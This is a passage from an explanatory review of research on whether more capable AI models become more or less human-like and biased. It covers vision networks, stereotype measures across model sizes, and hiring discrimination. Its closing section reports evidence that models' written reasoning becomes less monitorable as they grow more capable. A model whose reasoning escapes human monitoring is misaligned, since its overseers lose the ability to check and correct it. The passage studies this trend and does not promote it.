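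Past a certain accuracy, more accurate networks agreed less with people. The team then changed the training to penalise networks for differing from the human maps as well as for wrong labels. These networks agreed with people more and also classified images more accurately. Ordinary training had therefore been producing less human strategies, even though greater accuracy didn't require them.

Later studies give different answers depending on what they compare. Linsley and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, found a similar decline when they used networks to predict the responses of neurons in a brain area involved in recognising objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared networks' judgments of which images are similar with people's.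 The networks' size and architecture made almost no difference to how closely the judgments matched, while the training data and objective mattered much more.

Scale seems to have helped on another measure. Networks have tended to classify objects by surface texture, while people mostly go by shape. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported that their very large network followed shape in 87% of cases where the two conflicted. That is close to the human figure of 96% and well above the figures for earlier networks.

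A network that uses different image regions from a person can still be understandable. The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag used a strategy unlike a person's, but anyone could understand it once researchers had found it. Such differences make a network's errors harder for people to anticipate, which is a milder problem than being unable to follow its reasoning. The vision studies therefore support only the conclusion that higher accuracy doesn't by itself bring a network's strategy closer to ours.

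### Bias across sizes and generations

A larger model learns more of the patterns in its training text, including stereotypes. It also follows instructions better, which gives developers and users more influence over whether it acts on those stereotypes. The first effect tends to increase bias and the second can reduce it, so there is no strong reason to expect bias to consistently rise or fall as models grow more capable.

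Early comparisons suggest that a larger model could be more biased by default but less biased when told to avoid bias. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), which introduced more than 200 tests by hundreds of researchers, reported that social bias usually increased with model size when a question was ambiguous, though a suitable prompt could reduce it. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli and colleagues gave models of up to 175 billion parameters a simple instruction to avoid bias. Models with at least about 22 billion parameters could follow it, and they generally did so better with more size and more training from human feedback.

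The widest comparison is *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). Kumar, Jain and colleagues tested more than 50 models with adapted versions of Bai and colleagues' word-association and decision tests. Newer and larger models weren't reliably less biased, and some members of Meta's Llama series and OpenAI's GPT series scored as more biased than the models they replaced. Scores also varied widely between companies and among models from the same company. The study compared finished models, so a difference in bias between two models could come from size, data or safety training.

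*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and Wang, 2025) separates those causes further. It compared a model's word associations with the judgement it gave of its own answers when asked directly. As model size and training data increased, bias in the direct judgements fell while bias in the associations rose. Training models to match human preferences reduced bias in the judgements but had little effect on bias in the associations. Hofmann and colleagues had found the same split, in that larger models showed more covert prejudice in response to dialect but not more overt prejudice when race was named.

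In Bai and colleagues' experiments, larger models had stronger word associations, but their decisions about assigning people to roles were no more biased. A study's conclusion about whether size makes bias worse can therefore depend on how it measures bias.

Newer models differ from older ones more clearly in the direction of their bias than in its size. In the hiring comparison by Gao and colleagues, the oldest model favoured White-associated names, while most of the newer ones favoured Black-associated names. A measure of discrimination against Black applicants alone would show an improvement, but some newer models had a larger gap between the two groups than the oldest model did. The recent GPT-5.4 mini had no significant gap, but one model's result on one task doesn't establish a trend.

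Reasoning hasn't had a consistent effect either. It lowered word-association scores in only some model families, and in Pan and colleagues' tests it made individual decisions less stable.

### A separate answer for each half

There is fairly good evidence that language models' reasoning becomes more obscure, in a limited sense, as they grow more capable. Better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, the mechanism is clear, and direct measurements found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable, as expected. However, most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, and longer reasoning or different training can restore at least part of the lost monitorability, with tradeoffs. The trend also concerns what people can learn from a model's text. Tools that examine activations may improve too, and in the spider experiments the Jacobian lens worked better on the two larger Claude models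 than on the smaller one.

Models' reasoning does not consistently become more or less prejudiced as they grow more capable. Covert associations have often grown with model size, open prejudice has mostly declined, and the bias in hiring decisions has changed direction between generations. Safety training and the wording of the task explain these differences better than model size or release date, so a fairness test of one model provides little evidence about its successor.
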